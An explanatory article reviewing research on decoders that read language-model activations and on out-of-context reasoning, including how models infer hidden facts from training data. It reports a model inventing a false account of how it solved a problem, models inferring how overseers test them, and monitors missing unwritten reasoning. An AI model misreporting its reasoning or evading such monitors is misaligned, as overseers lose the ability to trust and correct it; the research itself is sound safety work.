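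In one test, the team asked Llama for prime numbers around the 10,000th, which it could not recall, and included the answer in the message as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a method, such as "some clever math and a dash of computational magic". The decoders revealed the hint much more often. Removing the 16-concept limit at test time gave the best result, and an ordinary LatentQA decoder came close, so the bottleneck made the system easier to inspect but less accurate. However, the decoders read activations from the message that contained the hint, so they may have detected that the message mentioned a shortcut, which is easier than detecting that the model used it.

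A test with injected concepts avoids this difficulty. For each of 58 concepts, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a paragraph about the concept and its activations on an unrelated paragraph. They added this difference to the activations for a message that said only "Hi.", and asked what the assistant was thinking about. The new decoder named the concept far more often than LatentQA or the subject model. On average, the new decoders were also better than LatentQA and direct questioning at recognising when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, was leading the model towards harmful output.

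More training data improved the decoder's answers, but the quality of the encoder's concepts levelled off somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens. SAEs that the team trained on the same text, with 50 active features instead of 16, kept improving and overtook the encoder. Other SAEs, trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, levelled off similarly. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting outputs is too easy a task for the encoder to keep learning new distinctions.

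Standard SAEs also gave more relevant concepts in the injection test. Both dictionaries reliably included at least one related concept among the 16 closest to the injected vector, but the SAE's concepts were more often directly on topic. However, a decoder performed poorly on the user questions when the team gave it a frozen SAE in place of the jointly trained encoder. Joint training did not produce a better dictionary for people to read, so its main benefit seems to be that the encoder and decoder work well together.

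The team returned to the decimal problem and asked the decoder what non-numerical concepts the model was considering. The decoder mentioned times or dates in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This agrees with the Monitor experiments, where silencing neurons had changed the model's answers. In their other example, the decoder attributed about half of the model's refusals of harmful requests to concern about legal liability, and a concept related to legal responsibility was active in 48 of 50 cases. This evidence is much weaker, because the description of that concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could well be active on harmless prompts too.

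### Reading activations without choosing a question

All of these decoders depend on the user asking the right question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic removed this requirement. One language model describes an activation in a few short passages, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The best versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so the text preserves much of what distinguishes one activation from another.

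The method proved useful when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations showed the model representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it began to reply. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. It is hard to think of a question for a SynthSys-style decoder that would have led them to those examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted statement is better evidence than an answer, because a decoder asked whether the user is Russian could guess from the question. The accuracy of question-answering decoders they trained shifted by about ten percentage points when they reworded the questions.

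The explanations contain many false details, though. They may name a particular king when the text only concerns his dynasty, so the researchers rely on general themes and on claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also cannot tell which part of an activation produced a given statement, whereas Huang and colleagues can trace an answer to a short list of concepts. The method also takes a lot of computation. Training on a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens, so reading every token of a long conversation is impractical.

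Demand for such tools may grow if models do more of their reasoning in activations and less in words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a transparency audit meant as a template for checking such models, urges researchers to keep developing both Anthropic's method and question-answering decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two by retraining their explanation model to answer questions, and it did better than a decoder with no earlier training on activations. But first training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation, which is simpler and takes less compute, often worked about as well.

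## What "Connecting the Dots" found about inference from training data

A decoder is most useful for finding information that nobody knows a model has, and a model may have such information even when its training data is carefully controlled. If developers delete every passage that states something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen, other documents may still contain hints, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and five colleagues asked whether a language model could combine such hints to infer the missing information.

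They did not work with dangerous facts, or delete anything from a real training set. They fine-tuned chat models on hints about harmless secrets and then asked the models about the secrets. The ability they were looking for is *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, or OOCR. Each task starts with a hidden value *z*, from which the researchers generate both the training documents *d* and the test questions *Q*:

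*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ ~ φₜ(*z*)  and  *Q* ~ φₑ(*z*)

Here φₜ and φₑ are the procedures that generate the documents and the questions, respectively, and "~" means "drawn at random from". The questions differ in form from the documents, so the model can do well on them only if it has inferred *z*. It must answer without the documents in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning. This reasoning is "inductive" because it combines many observations, and "out-of-context" because those observations appear only in training.

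Treutlein and Choi share first authorship and chose the order of their names at random. Choi developed and ran two of the five sets of experiments, Locations and Parity Learning, and made the figures. Treutlein ran the two tasks on mathematical functions, created the parity task and wrote the first draft. Jan Betley ran the coin experiments, and Owain Evans had the original idea and managed the project.

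### Finding Paris from distances

In the Locations task, five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) each have a code name such as "City 50337". Most training examples give the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. A single distance places the coded city on a circle around the known city. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which is correct. The known cities are all at least 2,000 km away, because a nearby one such as Versailles would make the coded city too easy to identify. Choi also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that it would not match a figure the model had memorised.

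The dataset pairs each coded city with 500 known cities and also includes distances and directions between the coded cities. With five wordings of each question, that makes 5,045 examples per coded city and 25,225 in total. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on this data ten times, with new code names each time.

The models predicted distances to cities they had not trained on with an average error of 283 km. When asked which city a code stood for, they named the right one 56% of the time, not counting refusals. They could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which of five dishes was common in the coded city, they put an average probability of 57% on the right one, compared with 20% for guessing. The wrong options came from neighbouring countries, so for Paris the model might have to choose boeuf bourguignon over beef Wellington.

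The models had some help, because every prompt in training and testing described the model as working for a GPS company that gives the world's cities code numbers. This gave it good reason to look for a real city. "Connecting the Dots" also deliberately used very famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but not from a small French city. This seriously limits what the result shows about deleted knowledge, because a fact that developers have removed is likely to be more like Ankara than Paris. The model will have read little about it and may know a more familiar wrong answer.

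### Functions, coins and parities

The *Functions* task uses 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as *x* + 14 or the remainder after dividing by 2, each with a meaningless six-letter name. A typical training example gives one input and one output. The fine-tuned models could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions, and could work backwards from an output to an input. They had trouble with functions that both multiply and add, like 3*x* + 2. Results were also erratic, as the models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of success with *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead.

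A model might write "*x* + 14" simply because it is a common sort of answer, so the researchers measured how often it gave that definition when asked about the other functions' names. A model that always gave one of the 19 definitions, regardless of the name, would average 1 in 19 on this baseline. The researchers used similar shuffled-prompt baselines for most of the tests because the obvious alternative, a model without the fine-tuning, often refuses to answer questions about names it has never seen. To check that the models were not relying on very common functions, they also trained some on sums with large constants, and these models could define functions such as *x* + 883.

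In *Coins*, each example reports one flip of one of four coins. Two coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. The biased coins land on their favoured side with a probability of 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the rest. Even an ideal observer needs 122 flips to tell a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin with 90% accuracy, so a model that succeeds must have combined evidence from over a hundred examples.

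When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8. But the models trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the probabilities assigned to the two answers to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The outputs therefore contained information about the coin's bias, although a user who asked a model trained on the 0.7 coin would have received the wrong answer. The models had also learned exaggerated biases, predicting heads over 90% of the time for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, which the team could not explain.

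A model can associate what it learns with a code name, but real documents may contain nothing similar. The *Mixture of Functions* task has no such names. Each training document contains three input–output pairs from one of two functions, and nothing in it indicates that there are two. The model must then pick exactly the two correct functions from a list of five. GPT-3.5 did this poorly, though better than the baseline, and it also identified the number of functions better than chance. The test prompts still looked like the training prompts, so the model may have associated the information with their format.

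The *Parity Learning* task has eight hidden variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each training example states whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even, which usually reveals little about any single variable. For instance, if A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + E is even, then D and E must differ, but either could be the 1. After training on 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value an average probability of 80% when asked directly about one variable.

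### Comparisons with prompting and with GPT-4

The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it. On all five tasks, this worked less well than fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably inferred the hidden values during training, since a model that cannot solve a task with the examples in its prompt is unlikely to solve it by recalling them when it answers.

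That argument is reasonable, but the comparison does not show that training is generally a better way to learn from examples. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, and the team had picked tasks that would demonstrate OOCR. They also did not let the prompted model reason in writing, which might allow a model to solve Locations with some school geometry. Prompting also worked better with newer models, although GPT-4o still fell short of fine-tuning on the parts of Locations that the team tested.

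The team fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out Functions because of the cost, and GPT-4 had higher average OOCR scores on all four. On three of them it was no better at the training task itself, so a closer fit to the data does not fully explain its advantage. This suggests that OOCR improves with scale, but OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models or their fine-tuning methods differed. The evidence from open models is mixed. On Parity Learning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was better than the 70-billion-parameter version at stating the variables' values, but the larger model was better at some tasks that used those values.

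### What the result means for deleted knowledge

*Connecting the Dots* presents OOCR as a potential obstacle to monitoring and controlling what models learn. In a forum post about the paper, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues add that a model might use scattered mentions of lie detectors and staged temptations to infer how its overseers test it. They thought both problems were unlikely with the models of 2024, because the tasks were so simple and the results so brittle. They were unsure whether ordinary pretraining data would make OOCR harder, because most of it is irrelevant to any given secret, or easier, because it is so varied.

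One commenter on the post found the results unsurprising and doubted that "reasoning" was the right word. The commenter argued that a language model already has some internal state for "*x* − 176", which lets it write the formula, invert it and answer questions about it. In this view, fine-tuning only connects the function's name to that state, strengthening the link slightly at each step because doing so improves the model's predictions.

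Another reader replied that the model's ability to put the rule into words was informative because nothing in the training had required it. The first reader answered that this ability also came from pretraining. One of the paper's authors then pointed out that the models were much more reliable at predicting outputs than at stating the rule, so the second ability does not simply follow from the first. Across models and functions, the correlation between predicting well outside the training range and giving the right definition was only about 0.16. One model got 82% of such predictions right for 1.75*x*, yet its definitions included 2*x* and 3.5*x*. Calculation errors may explain part of the mismatch, but the two abilities would probably be more closely correlated if fine-tuning only linked a name to an existing concept.

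The objection still helps show how far the results reach. In all five tasks, the model already had the concepts it needed and only had to learn which one applied. For example, it knew about Paris before it saw "City 50337". A developer who deletes a dangerous fact hopes the model will lack the concept, or at least a crucial part of it, and none of the five tasks tests whether a model can use hints to build what is missing. But calling the process pattern-finding does not make it safer, because a developer who has removed a fact still has a problem if the model recovers it through ordinary gradient descent.

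Removing the hints as well is possible in principle. Participants in the discussion suggested tracing which documents contributed to an unwanted answer, training the model to forget, or leaving out whole subject areas. Leaving out whole subject areas is the least precise option but may be the most robust, because people discovered some facts only through long experiments, and a model is unlikely to infer them from background material.

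### Later studies of OOCR

Betley and other researchers applied the idea to models' own behaviour in 2025. They fine-tuned models to make choices that fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. In some circumstances the models could then describe the pattern, for example by saying "I am risky", according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). The survey of earlier work in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code also said that the code they wrote was insecure. This is more encouraging for oversight than the 2024 result, since an auditor might discover a side effect of training just by asking the model. The same survey describes a model that was trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds and began to act more generally as if it were from the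 nineteenth century.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related kind of inference, in which a model uses facts stated outright in its training data to explain examples of behaviour it sees later. The paper suggests that this could account for an earlier finding that models learn more from sources that later training data confirms than from sources it contradicts.

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examine why OOCR succeeds or fails. Based on experiments with five language models, they argue that a single mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. The models associate concepts that occur together in fine-tuning, whether or not one causes the other, so the result looks like insight when there is a causal link and is a hallucination when there isn't. A model could therefore fill the gap left by a deleted fact with something false, which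 is safer for a weapon recipe but not for a drug interaction.

Mehri and Schütze (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some of the places, without revealing the rule, and then tested them on others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

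How well this worked depended strongly on how the model had stored the original relation. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear probe to read the continent from the model's activations on the place name. In each of eleven open models, the probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with later success across relations. After they controlled for the size of the relation, how often the places appear in pretraining text, and how well the model could recall the original answers, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82, so a model can recall a fact and still be unable to use it to make new inferences.

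This fits the forum reader's account, in which success depends on what is in place before fine-tuning. It also suggests that developers might be able to use probes to predict which inferences a model is likely to make, though so far the evidence covers only deliberate fine-tuning of models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A developer deciding what to delete from pretraining data needs to know what happens in much larger models when the clues are scattered through ordinary text.

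### Inference in training and unwritten reasoning in answers

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term for any non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the model's context. In *Connecting the Dots*, much of this reasoning happens during training. It can also happen while the model answers, as in Evans's example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts without writing either down. The food question in Locations probably involves both kinds of reasoning, since the model learns during training which city the code stands for and then has to get from the city to its cuisine when it answers.

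Recent findings about unwritten reasoning concern the second kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of its tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture.

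These results come from mathematics problems, which contain all the information needed to solve them, so they do not show that newer models are better at inferring hidden facts from their training data. But they weaken one of the defences proposed in 2024. In the forum discussion, a co-author of *Connecting the Dots* suggested that if a model tried to reconstruct dangerous knowledge by reasoning in writing, a second, cheaper model could read the reasoning and stop the first. Such a monitor would probably miss a fact that the model had already inferred in training, and it will catch less of the remaining reasoning as models need to write less of it down.
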